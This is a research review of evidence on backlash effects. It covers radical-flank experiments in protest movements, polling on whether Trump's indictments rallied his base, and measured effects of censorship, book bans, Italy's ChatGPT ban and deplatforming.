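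Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two experiments with 2,772 people to test whether radical groups raise or lower support for moderate ones. In one, participants read about an animal rights group that either held marches and teach-ins or blocked traffic and poured the blood and entrails of slaughtered animals over streets and meat trucks. Everyone then read the same description of a second, peaceful group.

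The peaceful group got more support when the other group had used radical tactics, and people saw the peaceful group's tactics as less radical by comparison. Radical demands, such as an end to all use of animals for food, had no clear effect of this kind. Average support for the peaceful group rose by only 0.24 points, from 5.01 to 5.25, while radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them by 0.95 points. In a second experiment, on climate groups, the moderates again gained about a seventh of a standard deviation.

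Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, also ran two experiments, one in Britain and one in the United States, which produced different results. Participants read an invented newspaper article about two groups that were both peaceful, both violent, or one of each. They then rated on a seven-point scale how willing they were to do things like join the group's protests or give it money.

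The 485 British participants read about two student groups, PlanetVeg and SuperGreens, protesting against a university's cuts to green catering. Support for PlanetVeg, the main group, averaged 3.36 when both groups were peaceful and 4.12, half a standard deviation higher, when SuperGreens harassed people and injured a security guard. The 455 American participants read about campaigners against fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas. Support for the peaceful group, Green Uintah, rose only from 3.56 to 3.83, which could have been chance.

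In the American experiment, support for the violent group, Stop Fracking, was instead lower when the other group, Green Uintah, was peaceful (an average of 1.91) than when both were violent (2.70). The British experiment showed no clear difference in the same comparison. The researchers suggest that the results may have differed because the American article, unlike the British one, described the two groups as former allies who had split over tactics. Only people who already sympathised with the environmental cause gave Green Uintah clearly more support when Stop Fracking was violent.

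In both experiments, the group that turned violent lost more than the peaceful group gained. The score for SuperGreens, the violent group, fell from 3.36 to 1.86, twice as much as the score for PlanetVeg, the peaceful group, rose. Whether the movement is better off therefore depends on which group matters more to its success.

Moderates may not gain much in practice. Simpson and colleagues point out that their participants read about both groups in quick succession, which makes the contrast sharper than it would be in the news. The large French experiment tested for a gain to a moderate climate group and found none.

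### Following real protests

Surveys taken before and after a real protest avoid the artificial reading tasks used in experiments, but they lack random assignment. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto the gantries above it. Social Change Lab had YouGov survey 1,741 people just before the campaign and 1,415 of them again just after it.

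Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to warm more to Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab concluded that it had found a radical flank effect outside the laboratory.

The link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for Friends of the Earth accounts for only about a third of the rise in that support. Average awareness went up by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point went with about 0.09 points more support. Multiplying these gives roughly 0.02 points, compared with an actual rise of 0.06. The obvious candidate for the rest is COP27, the United Nations climate summit, which opened the day before the blockade began. Yet *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026), from the Climate Emergency Fund, which funds disruptive climate groups, presents the whole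 rise of 2.02 million supporters on a related question in the same survey as evidence of the effect.

Social Change Lab argues that if news of COP27 had caused the rise in support for environmental groups, it should have raised support for climate policies too, but people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil showed no such increase. Their support for those policies fell slightly, though that could have been chance. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out that people who were already warming to environmental groups paid more attention to news about them.

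The pattern may also differ between groups. Knowing more about Just Stop Oil was associated with more support for climate policies among people who identified strongly with Friends of the Earth, but with less support among those who identified with it weakly. The same pattern in changes over the fortnight was too weak to rule out chance.

In 2023, members of Animal Rising got onto the racecourse at the Grand National, Britain's biggest horse race, and delayed the start. Social Change Lab surveyed 1,997 people before the race and 1,720 after it, according to Faunalytics' *Effects Of A Disruptive Animal Rights Protest*. The more people had heard about the protest, the less they agreed that society has a broken relationship with animals or needs to change how it uses them for entertainment. Rogers, Özden and colleagues, who ran the surveys, found this pattern only among people whose views were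 already unfavourable to animals. In the much smaller group with very favourable views, people who had heard more about the protest agreed more.

More than 400 media articles mentioned Animal Rising in a single day, and its sign-ups and donations jumped. The protest also lost some public sympathy, a trade-off that the activist's dilemma predicts.

Faunalytics' *The Long-Term Impact Of A Disruptive Animal Rights Protest* surveyed 1,356 people again six months later and found that the loss had largely disappeared. People who knew about the protest no longer held clearly worse views because of it, but they had also gone back to thinking about animal welfare as often as they did before the race. Any lasting effect could only have come from the new recruits and donations, and the surveys did not measure what Animal Rising did with them.

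In a separate poll, attitudes to animals improved over those six months whether or not people knew of the protest, according to The Ecologist's *The impact of protest*, so there is little reason to credit the protest. *Short and Long-Term Effects of Disruptive Animal Rights Protest* (Ostarek, Klein and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the early loss "might be a necessary short-term setback" on the way to progress. The surveys support the idea that the loss was short-term, but not that it was necessary.

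### Court rulings on gay marriage

Before they traced the removal of Iowa's judges to a few organised donors, Bishin, Hayes and colleagues looked for a backlash in public opinion. For *Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash* (2016), they recruited 2,402 people through Mechanical Turk and assigned each of them one of four invented news stories. One story described a state court legalising gay marriage, another described a state legislature doing so, and a third described a gay pride parade. The control story was about gun control.

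Afterwards, the researchers asked how warmly people felt towards gays and lesbians, whether they supported gay marriage and how much the issue mattered to them. They found no backlash in the sample as a whole, or among evangelical Christians or people who strongly believed in social hierarchy, the groups they had thought most likely to react.

An invented story might be too weak to anger anyone, so the researchers also used a real event. On one day in June 2013, two US Supreme Court rulings extended gay marriage to California and struck down most of a federal law against recognising it. The researchers repeated their survey for three days afterwards, according to UCI News' *Political science study co-authored by UCI debunks idea of public opinion backlash*. Opinions were almost identical to those before the rulings, despite enormous news coverage.

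Three days is too short to detect a reaction that builds slowly. Americans had also been arguing about gay marriage for years by 2013, so the control group had already heard the news that might once have provoked a backlash. Bishin and colleagues checked other, larger surveys and concluded that neither an earlier backlash nor an unrepresentative sample of volunteers could explain their result.

A small or brief loss like the one after the Grand National would not meet the researchers' definition of backlash, but they found no sign of such a loss either. The results may differ from those of the protest experiments because a court ruling does not block roads or give readers a badly behaved group to dislike. The researchers left open whether people might react through their behaviour instead of their opinions, or whether leaders and interest groups might react, as in Iowa.

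### Experiments on AI

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how people react to different tactics in protests about AI. The nearest studies deal with arguments and beliefs. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked 111 AI experts how various safety arguments changed their views. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who attended an event at Harvard. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not become strongly polarising, but the experiment concerned AI's economic effects.

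Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that some AI safety activists want to borrow from the climate movement and build broad public appeal. The climate experiments may be a poor guide for them. Nylund suspects that support for climate action survived dislike of the activists partly because so many people already saw climate change as urgent. Social Change Lab thinks that radical flanks may help most in large movements, where the public can easily tell the radicals from the moderates.

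AI safety has less of either advantage because its advocates have mostly worked behind the scenes. People who first hear of the cause when protesters block an office may have no moderate group to compare them with and no settled opinion to fall back on. An inexpensive experiment could test this by showing people a story about a peaceful vigil, a blockade or something unrelated, and questioning them again a few months later.

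## Surveys on the criminal charges against Donald Trump

On 30 March 2023 a Manhattan grand jury indicted Donald Trump, already the favourite for the Republican presidential nomination, over an alleged attempt to cover up hush money payments. Three more indictments followed by the end of August. Commentators began to argue that the charges were helping him, which could happen if Republicans saw them as an attack on their own side. This is the best-studied modern claim of a martyr effect, and the findings depend on whom researchers asked, when, and how they worded the question.

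### The polls and the donations

Trump's support among Republican primary voters rose from 43 per cent in mid-March to 50.8 per cent about three weeks later in the RealClearPolitics average of national polls, according to the news site FITSNews. His closest rival, the Florida governor Ron DeSantis, fell from 30.1 to 24.6 per cent, so Trump's lead doubled. Townhall quotes an analysis of YouGov's weekly polls in which the share of Republicans who wanted Trump to run rose from 50 to 63 per cent after 9 March, when news broke that he might be charged.

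By its own figures, Trump's campaign also raised money much faster after the indictment, taking in about $15 million in the three months before it and slightly more in the two weeks or so after. The Day's *Trump's indictment sparked $15.4 million fundraising bonanza* reports that almost 98 per cent of the later donations came from people giving less than $200, and that 24 per cent came from people who had never given to Trump. The average donation was below $50, which implies more than 300,000 donations.

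The donations look like a spontaneous rally, unlike the campaign against Iowa's judges, which depended on six contributions. Some regular donors may have given in April what they would otherwise have given in the summer, but that can't explain the new donors. But tens of millions of people vote Republican, so 300,000 donations are weak evidence of how many votes Trump gained.

### Other explanations for the rise

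Measuring the rise from mid-March makes it look bigger, because Trump's support was then at its lowest point of the year. A candidate at an unusual low often recovers anyway. Over the previous year, his support in the RealClearPolitics average had stayed between 43 and 53.3 per cent, according to The Christian Post. A Marist poll in February had also found his ratings among Republicans at their worst since September 2016, as Cook Political Report (2023) noted.

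Pollsters also disagreed about the size of the rise. In Reuters/Ipsos polling, Trump's support rose from 48 per cent on the Monday after the indictment to 58 per cent by that Friday, according to Political Wire's *Indictment Makes More Republicans Back Trump* (2023). Morning Consult, which questioned 3,488 potential primary voters, found a gain of only 3 points, to 55 per cent (The Washington Times, 2023). Part of any gain may not be real, because one side's supporters can become more willing to answer pollsters after political news.

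The weakness of Trump's rivals, especially DeSantis, may also explain his strength in the polls. The New Republic's *The Media Is Deluded About the Trump “Indictment Effect”*, an opinion piece, argues that Trump had always led, that DeSantis flopped almost as soon as he officially entered the race, and that Trump's rivals refused to use the charges against him. DeSantis repeatedly defended Trump over the indictments. If he did so because he feared angering Republicans who had rallied to Trump, this explanation overlaps with the martyr effect, since the indictment was partly responsible for the rivals' weakness.

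It is also unclear how long the rise lasted. Ipsos' *The indictment, the primaries, and 2024* reports that Trump jumped 10 points after the New York charges and then returned to about his earlier level. But the Center for Politics reported that polling averages still had him above 50 per cent in June. By then DeSantis had been losing ground for months, so the averages can't show whether the indictment's effect had lasted or something else was keeping Trump's support high.

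In June 2023 federal prosecutors charged Trump with mishandling classified documents, and this time his support did not jump. It was 53.8 per cent in FiveThirtyEight's average of primary polls the day before the indictment and 53.5 per cent soon afterwards, according to Political Wire's *What The Polls Say After Trump's Second Indictment* (2023). Nearly half of Republican primary voters still preferred someone else or were undecided, so he still had voters to win over. Perhaps most of those who would rally to him had already done so in March, or perhaps the documents case seemed less unjust, since surveys found that Republicans considered it the most credible of the prosecutions.

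### Asking people what changed their minds

Pollsters often ask people directly how an event affected them. In the April Reuters/Ipsos poll, 40 per cent of Republicans said the New York case made them more likely to vote for Trump, and 12 per cent said it made them less likely. Such answers seem to be direct evidence of a martyr effect.

Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, call this the change format and argue that it produces misleading answers. A loyal Trump supporter has no way to say "I still support him", so he says he is more likely to vote for Trump. Opponents likewise say they are less likely to vote for him. Graham and Coppock call this response substitution, because people state their opinion when asked how it has changed.

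Their alternative, the counterfactual format, first asks respondents how likely they are to support the candidate, then asks how they would have answered if they had never heard the news. The difference between the two answers is the effect respondents think the news had on them.

Suppose five Republican primary voters have just heard that prosecutors have charged their party's front-runner.

| Voter | Chance of voting for him now | Chance if they had not heard | Answer to the change question |
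|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 95% | More likely |
| B | 90% | 90% | More likely |
| C | 90% | 90% | More likely |
| D | 50% | 60% | Less likely |
| E | 30% | 30% | No difference |
| All five | 71% on average | 73% on average | 3 more likely, 1 less likely |

In the change format, 60 per cent say they are more likely to vote for him and 20 per cent say less likely, so a newspaper could report that the charges had rallied his party. In the counterfactual format, the charges lose him 2 points. Only voter D's opinion changed. Voters A, B and C already strongly supported him and used the change question to express that support.

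Graham and Coppock tested both formats on news that few people had heard, so that they could randomly withhold it from some participants and measure its real effect. They used ten pieces of information and analysed Democrats and Republicans separately, which gave 20 comparisons. The change format gave the wrong direction for the effect in 12 comparisons, and the counterfactual format did so in 3.

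One of the ten was an accusation of sexual harassment against Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican legislator in Minnesota. When asked the change question, 87 per cent of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support him, while most Republicans said it made no difference. In the experiment, however, Democrats' support barely moved, presumably because few would have voted for him anyway, and Republicans' support fell by 2 points on a seven-point scale. In the counterfactual format, Republicans estimated their own loss of support at only about 1 point, which was also wrong, but by much less than their answers to the change question.

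Barari, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Did Trump's Indictments Rally His Base?*, applied the two formats to the documents indictment. They surveyed 5,011 Americans about two weeks after the indictment and randomly assigned half to each format. They could not run an ordinary experiment because more than 90 per cent of people had already heard the news.

Among Republican primary voters who were asked whether the indictment changed how likely they were to vote for Trump, 43 per cent said it made them more likely and 16 per cent said less likely. Those who were asked the counterfactual questions put their chance of voting for him at 64.1 per cent on average, and said it would have been 65.7 per cent if they had not known about the indictment. By that measure, the indictment lowered their average chance of voting for him by 1.6 percentage points.

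Republican primary voters' beliefs about the allegations followed the same pattern. In the change format, 40 per cent said the indictment made them less likely to think Trump had mishandled nuclear secrets, and 16 per cent said more likely. In the counterfactual format, they thought it 2.5 points more likely that he had mishandled them than they would have without the indictment.

People who planned to vote in neither party's primary gave broadly similar answers in both formats. This supports response substitution, since people without strong loyalties have less loyalty to express in their answers. The 1.6-point drop is also roughly consistent with the polling averages, which barely changed.

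The counterfactual format still relies on people guessing about themselves, and their answer to one question may influence their answer to the next. The study also covers only the documents indictment, and participants who imagined not having heard about those charges still knew about the New York ones. The results give good reason to doubt the answers of the 40 per cent of Republicans who said in April that the New York case had made them more likely to vote for Trump, but they can't show whether he gained or lost votes in March.

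### The cost to the prosecutor

Trump spent much of 2023 telling his supporters that the charges were political, so his own words might have produced a martyr effect. Markovits and O'Donohue (2025), in *The Court of Public Opinion*, tested this with about 3,000 Republicans and independents. According to Dolan (2025), in *Elite rhetoric about Trump's prosecution had limited impact*, each participant watched one of three videos between October and December 2023. In one, Trump called the documents case "election interference". In another, the federal prosecutor, Jack Smith, said that the law applies equally to everyone. The third was unrelated and about artificial intelligence.

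Trump's video did not increase support for him, hostility towards the other party or support for retaliation, such as prosecuting Democrats. It made his supporters more likely to believe the allegations. O'Donohue (2024), in *Trump's Classified Documents Case Moves Public Opinion*, suggests they believed them more because Trump implied he had kept documents when he argued that other presidents would be guilty of the same thing.

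Smith's video persuaded some viewers that the prosecution was legitimate. It made people less likely to vote for Trump in the primary only if they already viewed him unfavourably. It did not change the voting intentions of people who liked Trump, but it sharply lowered their opinion of Smith, which the researchers call a "shoot the messenger" effect. Many of these people had previously known little about Smith, so the video may have been their first reason to form an opinion of him.

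This was a backlash that did not increase support for Trump, and a survey that asked only about him would have missed it. In Harvard Griffin GSAS's *A Dilemma for Democracy*, O'Donohue says that a parallel study in Brazil found that prosecuting former president Jair Bolsonaro slightly reduced support for him but significantly reduced trust in the courts. He also predicts that prosecuting politicians will strengthen their support within their own party, but his American experiment found no such gain.

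The experiment tested the effect of speeches about the charges, not of the charges themselves. People in all three groups already knew that Trump faced prosecution, so comparing the groups could not show whether the prosecution itself had helped him. Most participants had also heard Trump's complaints many times, so another minute of them was unlikely to have much effect.

In *Holding Trump Accountable Has Not Threatened American Democracy*, Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood compared 29,725 responses to a daily survey from before and after the documents indictment. After the indictment, Republicans felt warmer towards other Republicans and became slightly more willing to support breaches of democratic norms, such as ignoring court decisions. Both changes had disappeared about a week later. This short rise in group loyalty fits the martyr effect, though the researchers warn that the day-to-day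 changes are highly uncertain.

### Voters outside the party

Even a real gain among Republicans might not have helped Trump in a general election. *The Indictment Makes Republicans Like Trump More* (Political Wire, 2023) cites Politico's prediction, when he was first indicted, that he would get a temporary boost in the primary but lose standing with the wider electorate. In an August poll reported by Fortune (2023), seven in ten Republicans viewed him favourably, but only 35 per cent of all Americans did.

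There is little sign of the predicted loss, however. AP-NORC's *Half the public views Trump’s handling of classified documents as illegal* (2023) found that the share of Americans who thought Trump had broken the law over the documents rose from 47 per cent in April 2023 to 53 per cent in June, but his favourability stayed steady. Barari and colleagues found no clear effect on general-election voting among Democrats or among people who planned to skip both primaries.

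A conviction might have mattered more than a charge. *‘Guilty’ Verdict in New York Criminal Trial Could Result in Measurable Harm* (2024) reports a survey of nearly 4,000 registered voters by the advocacy group States United Action, conducted that spring before the New York jury reached its verdict. Asking some participants to suppose that a jury had found Trump guilty reduced his support by about 5 points among Republicans and 16 among independents, although the figure for independents could have been due to chance. These participants were imagining a verdict, and people often misjudge how they will react to news. The jury convicted Trump that May, and he won the presidency in November. His victory doesn't show that the charges helped him, since he could have lost votes over them and still won.

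The evidence for a martyr effect on Trump is strongest for donations. Some Republicans may also have moved towards him in March 2023, but the polls can't separate that from DeSantis's decline or Trump's recovery from a low point. The later charges did not produce another rise in his support, and the experiments don't support the idea that prosecution made him more popular nationally. They suggest that his loyal supporters' opinions were very hard to change in either direction.

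Court cases against other leaders have had different results. O'Donohue notes that a Turkish court's conviction of Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in the 1990s, when he was mayor of Istanbul, increased his popularity and helped him become prime minister. Brazil's courts barred Bolsonaro from office until 2030, which kept him off the ballot regardless of how his supporters felt. American law offers few ways to disqualify a convicted candidate, so the prosecutions could stop Trump only by changing voters' minds, and most of his voters had already decided.

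## Measured effects of bans and account removals

Much of the evidence on protests and prosecutions comes from polls. When a government bans a website, a library removes a book or a platform deletes an account, researchers can check what people did from records of downloads, loans, searches and visits. In some of these natural experiments the restraint worked, but in others it led people to use more of the restricted thing, or of something else the restrainer wanted to suppress.

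### China's block on Instagram

On 26 September 2014, protesters in Hong Kong began a sit-in over planned changes to the electoral system. Three days later the Chinese government blocked Instagram on the mainland, reportedly to stop people there from seeing pictures of police using tear gas. The Great Firewall, which blocks many foreign websites in mainland China, had blocked Twitter since 2009 but had left Instagram accessible.

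After the block, anyone who posted on Instagram from the mainland must have used a VPN or a similar tool. Researchers collected 419,279 Instagram posts tagged with a location in mainland China and counted how many people posted each day. The daily average was 3,376 after the block, about 53 per cent of the 6,368 before it. The researchers estimate that between 8 and 16 million people got round the block. The range is wide because nobody knows how many people in China used Instagram or how many of them tagged their posts.

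Some of these people may have had a VPN already, but earlier studies estimated that only 3 to 15 per cent of Chinese internet users evaded censorship. People also rushed to download VPNs, and one app, VPN Express, went from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth overnight. The people who stayed on Instagram had received more likes and comments before the block than those who gave up, which suggests they made the effort because they had more to lose.

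On the day China blocked Instagram during the Hong Kong protests, the rate at which people in mainland China created Twitter accounts jumped by more than 600 per cent. Twitter was also blocked there, but a VPN used to reach Instagram opens other blocked sites too. The protests themselves probably don't explain the jump, because there was no such rise in their first two days. Twitter use also didn't jump in Hong Kong, where the protests were taking place and Instagram still worked.

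Most of the newcomers showed little sign of being dissidents. Almost 80 per cent of the first accounts they followed belonged to entertainers, artists or sports figures. Politics in Hong Kong came up in 1 per cent of their first ten tweets, compared with 3 per cent of tweets by established users, but the gap had largely closed by their second day. Views of blocked political pages on Chinese-language Wikipedia, including pages about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, also rose sharply, although those figures include readers outside China.

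Some of the people who joined Twitter after the Instagram block kept using it. When the dissident Liu Xiaobo died in 2017, the researchers checked when the Twitter users discussing his death had joined. About three times as many as expected had joined in the week after the block. Sign-ups that week were about six times the normal rate, so each newcomer was only about half as likely as an ordinary new user to discuss his death.

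This is the gateway effect, and it doesn't depend on backlash. People who install a tool to see their friends' photographs also gain access to other blocked content, even if they don't resent the censorship or wonder what the government is hiding. Instagram lost about half its users, whereas a Streisand effect would have brought it more.

Suppose a government blocks a site with 100 users, none of whom has a VPN. If 53 of them install one, use of the site falls by 47 per cent, but the number who can reach every other blocked site rises from 0 to 53. The actual block may well have slowed the spread of pictures from Hong Kong that week, but it also led millions of fairly apolitical people to learn how to get past the firewall.

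The researchers don't conclude that censorship usually fails. Before the Instagram block, Hong Kong had around 65 times as many Twitter users per internet user as the mainland, so the small inconvenience of evading censorship was keeping nearly everyone on the mainland off Twitter. They expect a gateway effect mainly when a block is sudden, the blocked thing is hard to replace and the government doesn't punish evasion. China had acted more gradually against Google, slowing it down for years before blocking it completely in 2014. From November 2014, users and providers reported that VPNs were becoming less reliable, though it is unclear whether the government was reacting to the rush to reach Instagram.

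People who tag their location are an unusual group, and app rankings show which apps were downloaded more, but not how many times. The case is still strong because app downloads, tweets, new followers and Wikipedia views all changed at the same time.

### Book bans in American libraries

Since 2021 American school districts and public libraries have removed many books, mostly about race, gender or sexuality. *Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025) uses a library supplier's lending records from 38 states to test whether the bans changed how often people borrowed the books. It focuses on the 25 most frequently banned titles and compares them with 349 books on other subjects that people had borrowed about as often.

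In the six months after a book's first ban anywhere in the country, library loans of it rose 12 per cent relative to comparison books. Loans also rose by about 11 per cent in states without any bans. In Seattle, whose public library shared records by age group, children borrowed the banned books about 19 per cent more after bans began in other states. The increase came from children who had not recently borrowed books on race or gender.

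The whole increase came from books by less experienced authors, which people borrowed roughly 25 per cent more, while borrowing of books by authors who had published more did not rise. Books that attracted a lot of attention on Twitter gained about as much as those by less experienced authors, and the others hardly changed. The Streisand effect predicts this pattern, since the ban made people aware of a particular book. The ban did little for the author's other books or for similar books by other people, which a gateway effect would also have raised.

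The lending records combine all the libraries in a state, so Ananthakrishnan and colleagues could not see what happened in the districts that removed the books. A school that takes a novel off its shelves may well stop its own pupils from reading it, while news of the removal leads people in other states to borrow it. The removal would then have backfired as a way to reduce the number of Americans reading the book, but it would have worked for a parent who wanted it out of one school.

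The 12 per cent figure applies only to the top 25 of the 468 banned titles in the records. For the other 443, the estimated increase was about 1 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero. About 80 per cent of the 468 titles were banned only in batches of eight or more, so they shared whatever attention the ban received. The top 25 were more likely to be banned alone, and newspapers wrote about them more.

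*Book bans in political context* (Goncalves, Langrock and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion about the typical banned book. It examined bans in the 2021–22 school year, when American school districts banned more books than in any previous year. According to the journal's summary, *Book bans as political action* (2024), the banned books were not especially popular beforehand and the bans did not tend to increase their sales. The free-speech group PEN America counted 1,557 different banned titles in the following school year, as the Annenberg School for Communication's *Most U.S. Book Bans Target Children's Literature Featuring Diverse Characters* reports. If the pattern held, one could infer almost nothing about the other 1,500 or so titles from a study of 25 famous ones.

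Even for the 25 books, the bans may not explain all of the increase. The researchers chose these books by counting bans over the whole period, and a book that was becoming famous for some other reason might attract both more borrowers and more bans. But neither lending nor Twitter discussion was growing unusually fast before a book's first ban.

The people who campaigned for bans may also have gained from them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues collected fundraising emails from 245 political accounts and found that mentions of book bans rose after the first bans. Republicans sent more than 90 per cent of the emails that mentioned them. In states that had voted for Trump in 2020, donations of under $500 to Republican House candidates rose by about 30 per cent relative to donations to Democrats after the state's first ban, or about $800 a month for the average Republican candidate. The researchers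 found no such difference in states that had voted for Biden, or in all states with bans combined.

The researchers describe the link with donations as suggestive, because Republican donors in those states may have had other reasons to give more before the 2022 elections. But the link is consistent with Goncalves and colleagues' finding that bans were most common in right-leaning counties that had become less conservative over the previous two decades. Goncalves and colleagues interpret the bans as a largely symbolic way to rouse conservative voters where elections were getting closer. Politicians who want donations and votes have little reason to object if more people in other states borrow a banned book.

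### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the block in late April after OpenAI responded. Italian programmers' output halved, but that result covers only the first two working days of the block.

In the first version of their paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky measured output by "releases", finished versions of a program published on GitHub for others to use. On a typical day, only about 2.4 per cent of the programmers who listed an employer or other organisation published one. On the first two working days of the ban, that share fell by 1.2 percentage points in Italy relative to Austria and France, which is the source of the 50 per cent figure. Three broader measures of the same programmers' activity showed no clear change, and neither did releases by programmers who listed no organisation.

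The 2024 version, which replaced the first, covered four working days before the ban and four after it, and added Spain to the comparison. Kreitmeir and Raschky measured whether a programmer did any productive work on a given day. The ban had no significant effect on this across all Italian programmers. The programmers who did better without ChatGPT were the less experienced ones, who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later. They were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted a larger share of the changes they proposed. The result on accepted changes is firmer because it clearly remained significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested.

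The explanation changed along with the result. In 2023 the researchers thought programmers had lost time looking for ways round the ban. In 2024 they suggested that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with errors they couldn't spot, so a few days without it helped them. Models have since become much better at programming, so a ban today would probably set programmers back more.

The evidence of evasion is the same in both versions. On the first working day of the ban, Italian search interest in VPNs was an estimated 52 points higher on Google's 100-point index than it would have been without the ban. The average rise over the week was 21 points, so the interest faded quickly. Use of Tor, a network that hides where its users are, rose by about 9 per cent through its unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, but barely changed through its ordinary ones.

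This shows that some Italians looked for a way around the ban and that some found one. It doesn't show that the ban backfired, because neither version measured how many people used ChatGPT itself. Some programmers may not have needed ChatGPT, since GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, still worked. A VPN also opened up much less to Italians than to people in China, because Italy doesn't block most foreign platforms.

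### Removing influential people

Deplatforming often produces the same early burst of attention. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) covers 165 permanent or temporary removals of 101 people from Facebook, Instagram, YouTube or Twitter. Those removed included politicians, media personalities and figures from fringe movements.

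Earlier studies mostly counted posts or likes on one platform, which would miss an audience that had moved elsewhere. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues instead used Google searches for each person's name and visits to their Wikipedia page, which can capture interest from users of any platform. They compared each banned person with people banned later, so that everyone in the comparison group was also controversial enough to be removed eventually.

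Attention rose in the month before a removal and again in the month of the removal, then fell steadily. A year later, searches were an estimated 63 per cent lower and Wikipedia views 43 per cent lower than they would have been without the ban. The uncertainty is large, with plausible values from 46 to 75 per cent for searches and from 24 to 57 per cent for Wikipedia views, but both ranges are well away from zero. Someone looking only at the first month might have concluded that the bans were backfiring.

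The researchers argue that the true reduction is probably at least this large, because platforms usually ban people after a scandal, and scandals attract attention, so the fall would have been steeper without one. This argument is persuasive for the first few weeks. Over a year, however, someone might also lose their job, allies or television invitations because of the scandal, and interest in them could fade for those reasons too. The comparison group may also exaggerate the effect if people heading towards a ban tend to become better known on the way.

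The third of people who had received the most attention a year before their ban lost a significantly larger share of that attention than the others. They had averaged 12,977 Wikipedia views a day, compared with 100 for the rest. Because the ranking used attention from a year before the ban, it is unlikely that these people were ranked highly only because of an unusual peak. People banned for spreading misinformation also lost more attention than people banned for other reasons.

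Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recommend that platforms consider temporary bans because they found no significant difference between temporary and permanent ones. But their estimate is too imprecise to establish that the two work equally well. On Google, people with temporary bans could have kept anywhere from about half to more than twice as much attention as people with permanent bans.

Bans can reduce attention without reducing harm. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite studies which found that users banned from Twitter became more active and more toxic on Gab, a social network with looser rules. A ban can shrink someone's audience while making the remaining audience more extreme, and search counts would measure only the first change.

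### Parler's shutdown and Trump's Twitter ban

On 11 January 2021, five days after rioters attacked the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network with about 2.3 million daily users that was popular with the far right and conspiracy theorists. Parler stayed offline until 25 February. During that time, total use of fringe social media, including Gab and the video platform Rumble, rose above its level before the shutdown.

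That may not have been a backfire, because the riot had drawn attention to all of these sites, and some of the new visitors may never have used Parler. To separate the effect of Parler's removal from that of the riot, *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) uses data from volunteers who had let the research firm Nielsen track their browsing. It compares people who had used Parler in December with similar people who had used other fringe sites but not Parler.

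| Change in the chance of a visit on a given day | Desktop | Mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | down 7.4 points | down 17.6 points |
| Other fringe social media | up 10.9 points | up 15.9 points |
| All fringe social media together | no significant change | no significant change |

The first two rows don't add up to the third because one person can visit several sites on the same day. The shutdown nearly emptied Parler, but its users were about as active on fringe sites as they would have been otherwise. There is no good evidence that the shutdown made them more active. The matched groups contained only 400 people on desktop and 596 on mobile, so the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

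Twitter had banned Trump three days before Parler went offline. In *Deplatforming Donald Trump influences platform migration between Twitter and alternative sites*, Wei and Yang (2025) followed the desktop browsing of 12,400 American Twitter users from 1 January to 18 February 2021 to see whether the ban drove ordinary users away. They left out the day of the Capitol riot and the day after.

People's use of Twitter did not change immediately after the ban, though it drifted down slightly later. Visits to 28 alternative sites, which included social networks like Gab and news sites like Breitbart, jumped by 6 per cent and then declined. If the estimates are taken literally, visits had fallen back to their pre-ban trend after about eight days, but that trend is based on only five days of data, just after New Year. People who started using the alternative sites more did not generally use Twitter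 less.

The average combines different responses from readers of right-leaning and left-leaning news. Among readers of right-leaning news, the daily share using alternative social networks rose by about 9 percentage points, summed across sites, and by about 12 among the heaviest readers. No alternative network was among the 30 sites that gained most among readers of left-leaning news, and frequent readers of such news used Twitter more after the ban. Over the same period, readers of right-leaning news visited alternative news sites such as *The Epoch Times* less often. That drop was also about 12 points among the heaviest readers, so they may have replaced one kind of alternative site with another.

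Wei and Yang checked their results against YouTube, which banned Trump a few days after Twitter did, and most of the pattern did not appear there. This helps rule out the riot as the cause. Parler is harder to rule out because its users were displaced for most of the study period, and they may account for some of the movement to Gab and Rumble that looks like a reaction to Trump's ban. The study measured where Trump's audience went, not how much attention he kept, so it doesn't show whether the ban weakened him.

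### What separates the cases

The table compares the cases on the features that seem to matter most.

| Restraint | How people could get round it | Who the audience was | Use of the target itself | What happened elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China blocks Instagram | VPN | Habitual users | About half remained | Twitter sign-ups jumped |
| Districts ban the 25 most-banned books | Other libraries and shops | Few, for the lesser-known authors | Rose 12 per cent | No rise for similar books |
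| Italy blocks ChatGPT | VPN or Tor | Programmers and the public | Not measured | VPN searches rose briefly |
| Platforms remove 101 influencers | Fringe platforms | Followers and casual viewers | Attention fell 43 to 63 per cent | Not measured |
| Amazon stops hosting Parler | Other fringe platforms | Committed users | Almost stopped | Rose by about as much |
| Twitter bans Trump | Alternative sites | Very large and mixed | Not measured | Brief 6 per cent rise |

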